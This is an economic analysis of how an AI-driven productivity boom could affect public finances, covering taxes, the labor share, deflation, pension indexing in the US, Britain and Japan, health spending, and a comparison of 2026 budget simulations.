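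Congress could respond by taxing capital more heavily. But Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* that capital is harder to tax than labor because its owners are fewer and more powerful and can move it across borders. Some profits might not even appear on a tax return. A Brookings article described AI companies that reinvest almost everything they earn in data centers and power plants, leaving little taxable profit.

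The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, takes the opposite view. ITIF (2026) calculated that the US labor share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for tax revenue to drop, and that growth would bring revenue above its starting level by the following year. Over the past 73 years, the labor share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. ITIF also expects most displaced workers to find jobs in other occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes.

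ITIF is probably right that revenue would keep rising in dollars, and the EU results support this. But rising dollar revenue is a low standard for judging whether public debt is sustainable. If GDP grows by 12 percent, revenue grows by 9 percent and spending keeps pace with GDP, the deficit grows as a share of GDP. Revenue growth also depends on prices. When slow growth and falling prices keep GDP flat in dollars, even a small fall in the labor share reduces revenue. Transformative AI might also leave few other occupations for displaced workers to enter.

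Rising inequality among workers could help the budget. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* pointed out that, under unchanged policies, federal revenue rises when more income goes to people at the top. For example, if AI moved $100,000 of wages from several clerks to one highly paid manager, the government would collect more income tax on the same total pay. It might collect less payroll tax, because the Social Security tax applies only to wages up to a ceiling.

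### The falling US labor share

American workers' share of income has already fallen to a record low. For businesses outside farming, it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That share was as high as 66.2 percent in 1960, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%*, reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

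AI cannot have caused most of this decline, which began too early. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Haver Analytics, using a somewhat different measure, found a drop of about 8 percentage points between 2000 and 2022, and concluded that the further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". Interviewed in Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco credited the latest gains in profits to a decade of older automation, cost cutting and investment.

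Part of the decline in labor's share of income is only a change in how pay is classified. According to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who take their pay as profits to reduce their taxes. Many are doctors, lawyers and financiers who work in their own firms.

The fiscal cost so far seems modest. The labor share averaged 61.7 percent in the 1990s, according to S&P Global (2026), about 9 points above its current level. Businesses produce roughly three-quarters of GDP, so at the approximate federal tax rates given earlier, the decline would reduce federal revenue by about 0.8 percent of GDP a year. Yet federal revenue remains close to its fifty-year average of a little over 17 percent of GDP, perhaps because top incomes have grown so much.

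### How falling prices affect tax rules

Tax laws contain many fixed sums of money, most importantly income tax thresholds, so falling prices can change revenue even when real incomes don't change. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and pays nothing on the first $20,000 and 30 percent on the rest. The tax is $9,000, or 18 percent of income. The table shows the average tax rate after ten years if the threshold stays at $20,000 and if it follows prices.

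| Growth in real wages | Inflation | Threshold fixed in money | Threshold indexed to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| 6% | 2% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| 6% | −2% | 21.8% | 23.3% |
| 2% | −2% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| 0% | −2% | 15.3% | 18.0% |

When income tax thresholds are fixed in nominal terms, falling prices reduce revenue because nominal wages grow more slowly and less of each wage is above the threshold. Governments that rely on inflation to raise taxes quietly would lose the most. Britain, for example, has frozen its main income tax thresholds until 2031. If thresholds are indexed to prices, falling prices don't change the average tax rate, as long as the law lets thresholds fall. US federal brackets would fall with consumer prices, but not below the amounts set for a base year.

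Fast growth in real wages raises the average tax rate in both columns, which could offset some of the revenue lost from a lower labor share. If real wages do not rise, the bottom row applies even if output grows by 6 percent a year.

The US Social Security tax would also lose revenue because falling prices would freeze its ceiling on taxable earnings. The ceiling normally rises with average wages, but by law it can rise only in a year when retirees receive a cost-of-living increase. Retirees received no increase for 2010 or 2011 because inflation was weak, so the ceiling stayed at $106,800. If prices fell for ten years while nominal wages rose by 4 percent a year, the ceiling would not move, and a growing share of wages would be exempt from the tax.

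Sales taxes are usually a percentage of the price, so when prices fall, revenue depends on what people do with the money they save. In the earlier Baumol effect example, a household that kept buying the same quantities went from spending $50 each on goods and services to $5.40 on goods and $81.40 on services after ten years. A 10 percent tax on goods alone would raise $0.54 instead of $5, while a 10 percent tax on everything would raise $8.68 instead of $10. If the household instead bought enough extra goods to keep spending $50 on them, the goods tax would still raise $5. Most American states tax goods more fully than services, so they could lose more revenue than European countries, whose value-added taxes cover more services. Revenue from taxes set at a fixed amount per unit, such as the federal gasoline tax of 18.4 cents a gallon, buys more as prices fall.

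Capital gains taxes would bring in less if prices fell. Governments generally tax the difference between the purchase price and the sale price without adjusting for inflation. Suppose an investor buys a building for $100,000 and its value exactly follows the general price level for ten years. With 2 percent annual inflation, it sells for about $122,000, and at a tax rate of 23.8 percent the investor owes about $5,200 despite no real gain. If prices fall by 2 percent a year, it sells for about $82,000, and the investor has a loss of about $18,000 to deduct from other gains. If the building still sold for $100,000 after ten years of falling prices, it would have gained 22 percent in real value, and the investor would owe no tax on that gain.

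Under the same rule, most of the windfall that bondholders receive from unexpected deflation goes untaxed. Investors who sell their bonds early at a higher price owe tax on the profit. Those who bought at face value and hold the bonds to maturity get back the same number of dollars they paid, so they owe no capital gains tax, even though those dollars buy more.

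## Pensions, health care and public services under fast growth and falling prices

The cost of public pensions depends on how they are indexed. A pension that rises with wages costs more as workers get richer, while one that rises only with consumer prices takes a shrinking share of a growing economy. When prices fall, the cost also depends on whether the law allows pension cuts. Spending on health care and public services is usually not set by a formula, so it depends on wages, technology and demand.

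### Pension rules in the United States, Britain and Japan

US Social Security, about a fifth of federal spending, indexes benefits first to wages and then to consumer prices. To set a worker's first benefit, officials adjust past earnings for the growth of average wages and average the highest 35 years. According to the Cato Institute's *Social Security Policy Options Menu*, the 2026 formula then replaces 90 percent of average monthly earnings up to $1,286 and 32 percent of the next band. These thresholds also follow wages, so each generation's pension reflects the wages of its own time. The link to wages ends when the worker turns 60, after which the benefit can rise only with consumer prices.

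Social Security benefits are not cut when prices fall. Retirees get an increase only if third-quarter prices exceed their previous third-quarter peak (Congressional Research Service, *Social Security*, 2025). Third-quarter prices in 2009 were 2.1 percent below that peak, so retirees got no increase in January 2010, and their benefits were 2.1 percent higher than if the law had allowed a cut. The excess was 0.6 percent in January 2011 and 0.4 percent in January 2016. It disappeared each time prices passed their old peak, so the ban on cuts has cost little so far. If prices kept falling, the excess would grow every year.

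British state pensions rise each April by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent, a policy known as the triple lock. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026), the minister Torsten Bell said that the law requires only the link to earnings and that the rest is an election promise. Under the triple lock, unlike the American floor, later increases are not reduced to offset an earlier extra one. If wages and prices both fell by 2 percent one year, and wages rose by 6 percent the next year while prices rose by less, wages would end up 3.9 percent higher and the pension 8.7 percent higher.

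Curtice and Clegg (2026), in *What a ratchet!*, counted eight years since the triple lock began in which inflation exceeded earnings growth or earnings grew by less than 2.5 percent. The basic pension is now 11 percent higher than it would be if it had been linked only to earnings. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026), a British research group, put the extra cost at £16 billion a year. It expects the policy to cost between £5 billion and £40 billion a year by 2050, with the low end most likely if earnings grow steadily. If an AI boom raised wages quickly, the triple lock would therefore cost little more than a link to earnings.

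Japan's pensions have been meant to rise and fall with prices since 1973. But when prices began to fall, the government passed a special law to cancel the cuts for fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The health ministry feared that lower pensions would hurt a weak economy, according to The Japan Times' *Pensions face possible reductions* (2002), and the canceled cuts totaled 1.7 percent. The first cut, of 0.9 percent, came in fiscal 2003 (The Japan Times' *Public pension benefits to be cut by 0.9%*, 2003). By 2012 the government estimated that it was overpaying retirees by 2.5 percent (The Japan Times' *Pension cuts coming*, 2012).

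In 2004 Japan capped pension contributions, which are now 18.3 percent of pay for employees and employers combined, and adopted an automatic adjustment to fit benefits to the money available. New pensions follow wages and existing ones follow prices, but the government reduces any increase by the yearly percentage decline in the number of contributors, plus 0.3 percentage points for longer lives. If the number of contributors falls by 0.6 percent, the deduction is 0.9 points. With inflation at 2 percent, existing pensions then rise by 1.1 percent. With inflation at 0.5 percent, they stay the same, because the deduction cannot cause a cut. If prices fall by 1 percent, existing pensions also fall by 1 percent, and the deduction does not apply.

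The deduction did not apply until fiscal 2015, because the government first had to remove the old overpayment. *Pension Security*, from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, lists only five more uses by 2025. The government used it again for fiscal 2026, raising basic pensions by 1.9 percent when wages had grown by 2.1 percent and prices by 3.2 percent (Jiji Press, *Japan to Raise Basic Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2026*). *Japan's Public Pension* (Hosen, 2010) found that deflation had made real pensions substantially higher than planned, at the expense of younger generations. Since 2018 Japan has carried missed deductions forward to later years, but this works only if inflation returns. Ten years of falling prices would leave postponed cuts totaling almost 9 percent.

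### One pension over ten years

The tables follow a pension of $1,000 a month in a country where the average wage is $2,500 a month, so the pension starts at 40 percent of the wage. Buying power is measured at starting prices. In the first table, real wages and output both grow by 6 percent a year.

| What the pension follows | Buying power, 2% inflation | Share of wage, 2% inflation | Buying power, −2% inflation | Share of wage, −2% inflation |
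|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with cuts | $1,000 | 22% | $1,000 | 22% |
| Prices, no cuts | $1,000 | 22% | $1,224 | 27% |
| Wages | $1,791 | 40% | $1,791 | 40% |
| Triple lock | $1,791 | 40% | $1,791 | 40% |
| Nothing (fixed in money) | $820 | 18% | $1,224 | 27% |

When prices fall, a ban on pension cuts keeps the pension at $1,000, the same as a fixed pension would. Under either rule, retirees gain 22 percent in buying power but still fall far behind workers. The triple lock costs nothing extra, because money wages still grow by 3.9 percent a year, above the lock's 2.5 percent floor.

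In the second table, output still grows by 6 percent a year, but real wages do not grow at all.

| What the pension follows | Buying power, 2% inflation | Share of wage, 2% inflation | Buying power, −2% inflation | Share of wage, −2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with cuts | $1,000 | 40% | $1,000 | 40% |
| Prices, no cuts | $1,000 | 40% | $1,224 | 49% |
| Wages | $1,000 | 40% | $1,000 | 40% |
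| Triple lock | $1,050 | 42% | $1,567 | 63% |
| Nothing (fixed in money) | $820 | 33% | $1,224 | 49% |

The triple lock is by far the most expensive rule if prices fall. In money terms, wages fall by 2 percent a year while pensions rise by 2.5 percent, so the pension climbs from 40 to 63 percent of the wage. The country could afford this, since output has grown by 79 percent and the pension by only 57 percent. But if contributions from wages fund pensions, the contribution rate must also rise by 57 percent, for example from 18 to 28 percent of pay.

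### The effect of growth on Social Security's total cost

Economists disagree about how much growth would help Social Security. Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model told Reuters that faster growth would do little to curb its cost, because benefit claims follow average wages. Dynan and colleagues emphasized that benefits already being paid follow prices, so total spending rises by less than GDP.

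A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the same number of people retire each year, each draws a pension for 20 years, and real wages have long grown by 2 percent a year. The average pension is then 83 percent of a new retiree's pension, because older retirees' benefits have fallen behind wages. If wage growth jumps to 6 percent, the average falls to 65 percent after ten years. Over those ten years, pension spending grows by 39 percent in real terms but falls by 23 percent relative to wages.

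Deflation would cancel about half of that relief. If prices fall by 2 percent a year and benefits cannot fall, then after ten years the average pension is still 74 percent of a new one, and spending has fallen by only 12 percent relative to wages. For a program that costs about 5 percent of GDP, the difference is roughly half a percent of GDP a year, provided wages keep their share of national income.

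### Pensions fixed in money and the funds that pay them

Many private pensions, including most traditional company pensions in the United States, pay a fixed amount of money once they start. Retirees therefore gain from deflation, but the pension fund may not be able to pay them.

A fund's solvency depends on interest rates because it has to hold enough today to cover payments due decades from now. Suppose it owes $1 million in 20 years. At 4 percent interest, it needs $456,000. If rates fall to zero, it needs the full $1 million, and if they rise to 8 percent, it needs only $215,000.

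The effect on the fund then depends on its investments. If it put its $456,000 into bonds that make a single payment after ten years, those bonds would be worth $676,000 at a zero rate, or 68 percent of what the fund needs. At 8 percent they would be worth $313,000, or 146 percent. 20-year bonds of the same kind would match the promise at any interest rate. A fund that held shares could do well in an AI boom, but only if it owned the companies that profited.

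The Netherlands had strict rules for such shortfalls, which De Tavernier and Boulhol described in a study of automatic pension rules in OECD countries. A Dutch fund had to freeze pensions when its assets fell below 110 percent of its obligations, and cut them if assets stayed below 104.2 percent for more than five years. After the 2008 financial crisis, low interest rates and longer lives forced several funds to make cuts, and public anger led the government to suspend part of the rules.

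If nothing else changed, the fund with 68 percent of what it needs would have to cut pensions by about 35 percent to get back to 104.2 percent. If prices fell by 2 percent a year, pensioners would regain less than half of the lost buying power in ten years. Taxpayers would probably have to cover part of the shortfall, since governments insure many private pensions and owe pensions to their own employees.

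Higher interest rates make a pension fund more solvent, but they can leave it short of cash. Many British pension funds had used borrowed money to match their long-term promises. When bond yields jumped in September 2022, lenders demanded more collateral, the funds had to sell bonds quickly, and the Bank of England bought bonds to stop the fall in prices. A jump to the interest rates in some models of transformative AI would be far larger.

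### Health care, longer lives and public services

AI could make health care cheaper by automating diagnosis, paperwork and drug discovery, but the parts that still need people would become more expensive. Suppose a treatment costs $500 in staff time and $500 in drugs, tests and equipment. Over ten years, AI halves the cost of the drugs, tests and equipment, while staff pay rises with real wages by 79 percent. The treatment then costs $1,145 in starting-year prices, up from $1,000, but its cost as a share of an average worker's pay is 36 percent lower. If patients responded by using 56 percent more treatment, health care would take the same share of wages as before.

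Budget forecasts allow for some of this extra use. Dynan and colleagues noted that CBO expects Medicare, the US health program for older people, to cost more per person in the long run when GDP per person rises. Faster growth would leave fewer people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, so its cost would rise somewhat less. But if AI replaced workers instead of raising their pay, more people could qualify.

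Falling prices would also shift more of Medicare's cost from retirees to the government or to other enrollees. Most retirees pay their Medicare premium out of their Social Security benefit, and by law a premium increase cannot reduce the remaining benefit. When benefits did not rise in 2016, this rule protected about 70 percent of Medicare enrollees from the full premium increase, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024, after a normal increase in benefits, it protected about 0.5 percent. Under lasting deflation, it could protect most enrollees every year.

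Better medicine would also mean that people draw pensions for more years. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) includes a simulation in which AI lowers death rates and increases the number of people drawing old-age benefits. The added cost depends heavily on how pensions are indexed. If retirement lasts 25 years instead of 20, pensions that follow wages cost 25 percent more. If pensions follow prices after the first payment, the increase is about 19 percent with real wage growth of 2 percent a year and 11 percent with growth of 6 percent, because the added years come when the pension is smallest relative to wages.

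Several countries raise the retirement age automatically as people live longer. Denmark, Estonia, Greece and Italy add a full year of work for each extra year of life expectancy, while Finland, the Netherlands and Portugal add two-thirds of a year, which keeps the share of adult life in retirement roughly constant. These rules suit slow gains in life expectancy. If AI added five years to life expectancy within a decade, Italy could raise its retirement age by only 15 months in that time, because it adjusts the age every two years, by at most three months. It would have to make the rest of the five-year increase later.

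Raising the retirement age may also be unfair to people who die younger. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What are the effects of the ‘triple lock’* (2025) argued that keeping the triple lock and paying for it with a higher pension age favors better-off people, who live longer. De Tavernier and Boulhol, responding to the general objection, argued that if everyone lives longer, leaving the age unchanged also favors some groups over others, so linking it to life expectancy is roughly neutral. Their argument holds only if poorer people live longer too. Raising the age would also save much less if AI left older workers without jobs.

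Schools, courts and the police face the same wage pressure as hospitals. If a school's budget follows consumer prices while teachers' pay follows wages, then after ten years of 6 percent real wage growth the school could pay for 44 percent fewer teachers. The result is the same when prices fall, if the budget falls with them. Parliaments would have to raise spending, accept fewer staff or automate some of the work. Voters may also want more public services as they get richer, as Bastani and colleagues found for the European Union.

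### Linking first pensions to prices

The most common proposal for saving money on Social Security is to tie initial benefits to prices instead of wages. Using 2024 projections, the Social Security Administration's actuaries estimated in *Summary of Provisions That Would Change the Social Security Program* that starting this in 2031 would close 85 percent of the program's 75-year shortfall. The shortfall has since grown from 3.5 to 4.42 percent of taxable pay, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Flat-Rate COLA for Social Security*, so the same change would now probably close a smaller share of it.

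Fast growth would make this reform much harsher. Suppose new retirees' pensions start at 40 percent of the average wage, and starting pensions then follow prices instead of wages. People who retire ten years later would start at 33 percent if real wages grew 2 percent a year, and at 22 percent if they grew 6 percent. Huston (2024) warned in *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* that under some versions the cuts could keep growing even as the program's finances improved. Workers would pay lower taxes now but receive smaller pensions later, and the youngest would lose most.

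A milder version, progressive price indexing, keeps benefits linked to wages for low earners, links them to prices for the highest earners and uses a mix of the two for everyone in between. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculated in *Waiting To Rescue Social Security Has Weakened Our Options* that this would have made Social Security permanently solvent if Congress had adopted it in 1995, but would save much less now. Progressive indexing protects the poorest retirees, but it could weaken support for the program among middle earners, whose pensions would shrink relative to what they paid in.

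### Keeping retirees in step with workers

The case for letting retirees share in growth is stronger when growth is fast. If real wages grow 2 percent a year, a woman who retired 20 years ago on a price-indexed pension receives 67 percent as much as someone with the same career who retires today. If they grow 6 percent a year, she receives 31 percent. Dynan and colleagues asked whether people would see such a gap as how the program normally works or as a breach of the contract between generations.

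Price indexation may also fail to protect retirees' standard of living. Older people buy a lot of personal care. If nursing-home fees rise with wages, a price-indexed pension that fully covers those fees today would cover only 56 percent of them after ten years of 6 percent growth.

However, many retirees own homes and shares, and workers may need help more. Curtice and Clegg found that typical British pensioners now have about the same income as typical working-age people and are less likely to be poor than the rest of the population. They would replace the triple lock with a "smoothed" earnings link, similar to a system in Australia. Pensions would rise with prices when inflation exceeded wage growth, then grow more slowly than wages until they returned to their old share of earnings.

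Britain's experience suggests that price indexation is hard to sustain politically. Its state pension followed prices from 1980 to 2010 and fell far behind wages. Governments then promised to restore the link to earnings, and later went further with the triple lock. If a government counted on decades of savings from price indexation during an AI boom, voters could demand pension increases that undo those savings.

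### Links to GDP or to total wages

When today's workers pay for today's pensions, pension spending can grow as fast as total wages without a higher contribution rate. For this reason, the OECD's *Recent pension reforms* suggested tying pensions to total contributions or to a close substitute such as total wages. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania use versions of this. Italy uses GDP growth to calculate how fast workers build up their pensions, which works equally well only if labor's share of income stays constant.

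AI could break that condition. Suppose output grows by 6 percent a year for ten years while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. Real GDP rises by 79 percent, but total real wages rise by only 49 percent. If pension spending follows GDP, the contribution rate has to rise by a fifth, for example from 18 to 21.6 percent of pay. If spending follows total wages, the rate can stay the same, but pensions fall as a share of GDP along with wages. A government that wants retirees to share in the profits from machines would need to link pension spending to GDP and tax those profits.

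A country can also limit retirees to a small share of growth. When growth exceeds 3 percent, Portugal raises its lowest pensions by inflation plus a fifth of real GDP growth. If the economy grew 6 percent a year for ten years, those pensions would gain about 13 percent in buying power, while wages that kept pace with output would gain 79 percent.

### Removing the ban on pension cuts

Letting pensions fall with prices would save money without reducing what they can buy. Retirees would lose only an unplanned gain that younger taxpayers would otherwise fund. But retirees with fixed rents or debts would be worse off, and lower payments could weaken spending in a slump, as Japanese officials feared. Masujima and Morishige (2012) went further in *Effects of deflation on Benefits and Burdens of the Pension*, arguing that Japan's deduction should also apply while prices are falling, which would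 reduce real pensions.

A compromise is to freeze pensions during deflation and recover the excess later, as the United States does. Recovery is slow after a long deflation. If prices fell by 2 percent a year for ten years and then rose by 2 percent a year, American retirees would receive no increase for another ten years. Many would die before the government had recovered the excess, and the survivors' buying power would fall every year until then.

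Governments have often abandoned such rules once they began to hurt. Germany does not allow its pension value to fall in nominal terms. Until 2018 it offset each canceled cut with smaller increases later, but it then suspended these offsets until 2025. Spain adopted a formula in 2013 that held pension increases to 0.25 percent a year. After inflation picked up and pensioners protested, parliament overrode the formula in 2018 and suspended it the next year. Sweden's rule survived even though it reduced nominal pensions after the 2008 crisis. All the main parties had agreed on it, and the government later softened it by spreading each reduction over three years.

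## What budget simulations of an AI productivity boom find

Budget simulations combine growth, interest rates, taxes and spending rules in one projection. Those published in 2026 mostly find that an AI productivity boom would slow the rise in US debt but not stop it. They assume growth far below transformative rates, and none includes a scenario with falling prices.

In the table, each result is the difference from the same study's projection without the boom, in percentage points of GDP.

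| Study | Added growth per year | Inflation | Interest rates | Job losses | End year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 point | CBO forecast, about 2% | Rise with productivity growth | None to 6% of workers | 2056 | Debt 39 to 49 points lower |
| Harris and colleagues | "Once-in-a-generation" boom | No deflation scenario | Rise | None, or about 6 million workers | 2036 | Deficit 4 to 5 points lower, perhaps less than half that with side effects |
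| Budget Lab at Yale | About 0.7 points | No deflation scenario | Rise | None, or fewer people in the labor force | 2035 | Debt 18 points lower, or 6 to 10 with job losses |
| KfW | 0.2 or 0.4 points | Same in every scenario | Constant, or fall | None | 2056 | Debt 24 or 46 points lower, or 40 or 72 if rates fall |
| OECD | Not given | Not given | Not given | None, employment rises | 2036 | Debt 10 points lower |
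| Penn Wharton growth path | 0.15 to 0.2 points | CBO forecast | Not given | None | 2035 | Debt about 3 points lower |

### Four scenarios for the United States

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner started from CBO's projection that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They added faster growth in total factor productivity and assumed that Congress would not change any policies. They mostly used CBO's estimates of how the budget responds to such growth.

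| Scenario | Added productivity growth | Loss of workers | Who receives the added income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Gains only for capital | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

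If the gains are shared, productivity in the business sector grows by 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. Firms also invest more, so GDP is about 5 percent above CBO's projection after ten years and 16 percent above it after thirty. This extra growth offsets about half of the projected rise in the debt ratio. If only the richest fifth of households gain, the debt ratio is another 10 percentage points lower, because their average federal tax rate is 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

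In that scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any time because of AI. By comparison, Chinese competition eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. The AI job losses do not change the estimate because Dynan and colleagues assumed that the people who still have jobs make up for all the lost work, perhaps by working longer hours. If they did not, GDP would be lower and the debt ratio higher. The estimate also leaves out the additional benefits that unemployed people would claim under existing programs.

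When all the gains go to capital, the boost to growth is twice as large, but debt still ends at 126 percent of GDP because the government collects much less from each added dollar. Dynan and colleagues assumed that half of the new capital income would come from investments that only just cover their costs, where the tax rate is about 10 percent. The other half would come from existing assets and unusually high profits, where the rate is about 28 percent. The average is 19 percent, which they lowered to 15 to allow for tax evasion.

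If workers in the richest fifth shared in these gains, the tax rate would be 25.9 percent and debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, well below its current level. The lower tax rate on capital therefore costs the government 45 points of GDP over thirty years. This is plausible because the added income is about 26 percent of GDP by 2056, so taxing it at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent reduces annual revenue by 2.8 percent of GDP.

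The scenarios include no new help for people who lose out, although Dynan and colleagues expected strong pressure for it. They calculated that an annual basic income of $15,000 for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defense and interest. At today's GDP, about three years of these payments would offset the entire 49-point reduction in debt.

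### Where the savings come from

Most of the improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the shared-gains scenario, lower noninterest spending as a share of GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points. The reduction averages about 1 percent of GDP a year over thirty years. Revenue contributes only 2 points. Faster growth pushes people into higher tax brackets, but this raises revenue by 0.14 percent of GDP after three decades.

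The remaining 7 points are the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. A larger economy reduces existing debt relative to GDP, but CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does, as in the Ramsey rule when γ is 1. If rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

Spending lags behind GDP partly because existing Social Security benefits follow prices and partly because of CBO's assumptions. In its alternative scenarios, CBO assumes that faster growth does not raise Medicare costs for the first ten years. It also assumes that growth does not affect spending on food assistance, veterans' benefits and several smaller programs.

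Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year to pay for defense, research and transportation, also shrinks relative to GDP. In CBO's alternative scenarios, faster growth never increases this spending. Dynan and colleagues thought this unrealistic and let it rise in line with GDP after the first ten years and a five-year transition. By 2056 it still takes only 4.5 percent of GDP, down from 6.1 percent in 2025.

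### Why the savings may be partly illusory

Dynan and colleagues doubted that Congress would let so much spending grow more slowly than the economy. Revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and the smaller benefit programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defense spending has shown none for three. If Congress continues this pattern, part of the projected saving will not occur.

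By their breakdown, if all spending except interest kept pace with GDP, the improvement would shrink from 39 points to about 9. If Congress also cut taxes to keep revenue at the same share of GDP, only 7 points would remain. That is the worst case, because Social Security and the large health programs are not part of the historical pattern. The saving on Social Security is more secure than the rest because current law already produces it, but Britain's experience with price-indexed pensions suggests that voters may not keep accepting it for thirty years.

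The meaning of "unchanged policy" is also unclear when an economy grows quickly. Dynan and colleagues asked whether most people would see a decline in public spending relative to private spending as a continuation of current policy or as a change. Getting richer has not made budget decisions easier. They noted that the typical American's real income is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, yet few voters want higher taxes or lower benefits.

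The last American productivity boom did not bring lasting budget surpluses. In 2001, the Congressional Budget Office was still projecting total surpluses of $5.6 trillion, according to *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a study for the German development bank KfW. Tax cuts, two wars, the financial crisis and the pandemic followed. The wars and the pandemic had nothing to do with productivity, but the tax cuts were partly a response to the surpluses.

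### A larger boom with side effects

Harris and colleagues looked only ten years ahead and found a much larger effect. A once-in-a-generation productivity boom like earlier ones would reduce the federal deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove 2026) gives the reduction in dollars. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and nominal growth of 4 percent, a deficit of 2 percent would lower the debt ratio by about 2 points a year.

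But an AI boom might differ from earlier ones, and Harris and colleagues estimated that five side effects could cancel more than half of the gain:

- People live longer, which adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- Income moves from wages to capital, and the average tax rate falls.
- About 6 million fewer people work, so more of them claim benefits and fewer pay taxes.
- Higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
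- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade.

If more than half of the gain disappeared, the deficit would be at least 4 percent of GDP, and the debt ratio would stay level or keep rising slowly.

Most of that loss has to come from lower employment and the shift toward capital, because the other three effects are too small. Interest costs $60 billion a year and defense about $35 billion on average. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo 2026) puts government spending per retiree at $42,400 a year, so 3 million more retirees would cost about $127 billion. Together these total a little over $200 billion a year, while half of the gain is $1.1 trillion. Even if they were 50 percent higher, they would explain less than a third of the loss.

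AI's effects on health care could also make its overall effect on the budget negative. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) estimated that by 2044 AI could increase the annual deficit by as much as 1 percent of GDP or reduce it by as much as 1.5 percent of GDP. The estimates include AI's effects on productivity, death rates, the price of health care and demand for it. Cheaper care would save the government money, but longer lives and additional treatment could increase its spending.

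### Job losses and help for displaced workers

The Budget Lab at Yale's May 2026 scenarios separate the cost of job losses from the benefit of growth. They assume labor productivity grows 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, debt would be about 100 percent of GDP in 2035 if everyone who wanted a job still had one, compared with 118 percent without the boom. If many people left the labor force and the government gave each of them $5,500 a year, roughly what it now spends on an unemployed worker, debt would be 108 percent. If it gave each of them as much as it spends on a retiree, debt would be 112 percent.

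Angelo presented this as a choice between controlling the debt and supporting displaced workers, but losing the workers appears to cost more than helping them. If 6 million people left the labor force, as Harris and colleagues assumed in their more disruptive scenarios, paying each of them $5,500 a year would cost $33 billion annually. That is less than 0.1 percent of GDP and would add less than one percentage point to the debt ratio over ten years. Most of the 8-point difference between full employment and modest aid must therefore come from lower output and lost taxes. Raising the aid almost eightfold adds only 4 more points.

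Accounts of the effect on the deficit differ. Axios reported that with full employment the 2035 deficit would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, an improvement of 2.5 points. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026), a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way, puts Yale's figure for the improvement at about 1.6 points, or 0.8 with job losses and some aid. In both accounts, job losses remove a large part of the gain.

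In July the Budget Lab also allowed for a falling labor share. The additional revenue it estimated for 2030 would cover only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects that year, according to Axios.

### What happens if interest rates do not rise

The KfW study is the most optimistic, although it assumes a smaller boost to growth than the Brookings and Yale studies. Without AI-driven growth, debt reaches 185 percent of GDP in 2056. Adding 0.2 percentage points to annual growth lowers that to 161 percent, and adding 0.4 points lowers it to 139 percent.

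Bales assumed that revenue rises by 1.53 percent for every 1 percent of additional GDP, a figure from Kung, Lustig and Paron, and that spending hardly responds. Under these assumptions, 0.4 points of added growth would raise revenue by more than 1 percent of GDP after thirty years. CBO's estimate for slightly faster growth is much lower, at 0.14 percent. Bales warned that Congress could eliminate the extra revenue by cutting tax rates or making tax brackets rise with wages.

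The interest rate on new borrowing also stays at 4.3 percent in the main version, however fast the economy grows. In another version, it falls by 0.3 percentage points for every 0.1 point of added growth. With 0.4 points of added growth, the rate drops to 3.1 percent and debt reaches only 113 percent of GDP in 2056. Bales called this an extreme assumption, since economic theory and most studies suggest that faster growth raises interest rates or barely affects them. CBO's rule of thumb that each point of debt adds 0.015 points to interest rates also implies a smaller effect. A debt ratio 46 points lower would reduce rates by 0.7 points, and only at the end of the thirty years.

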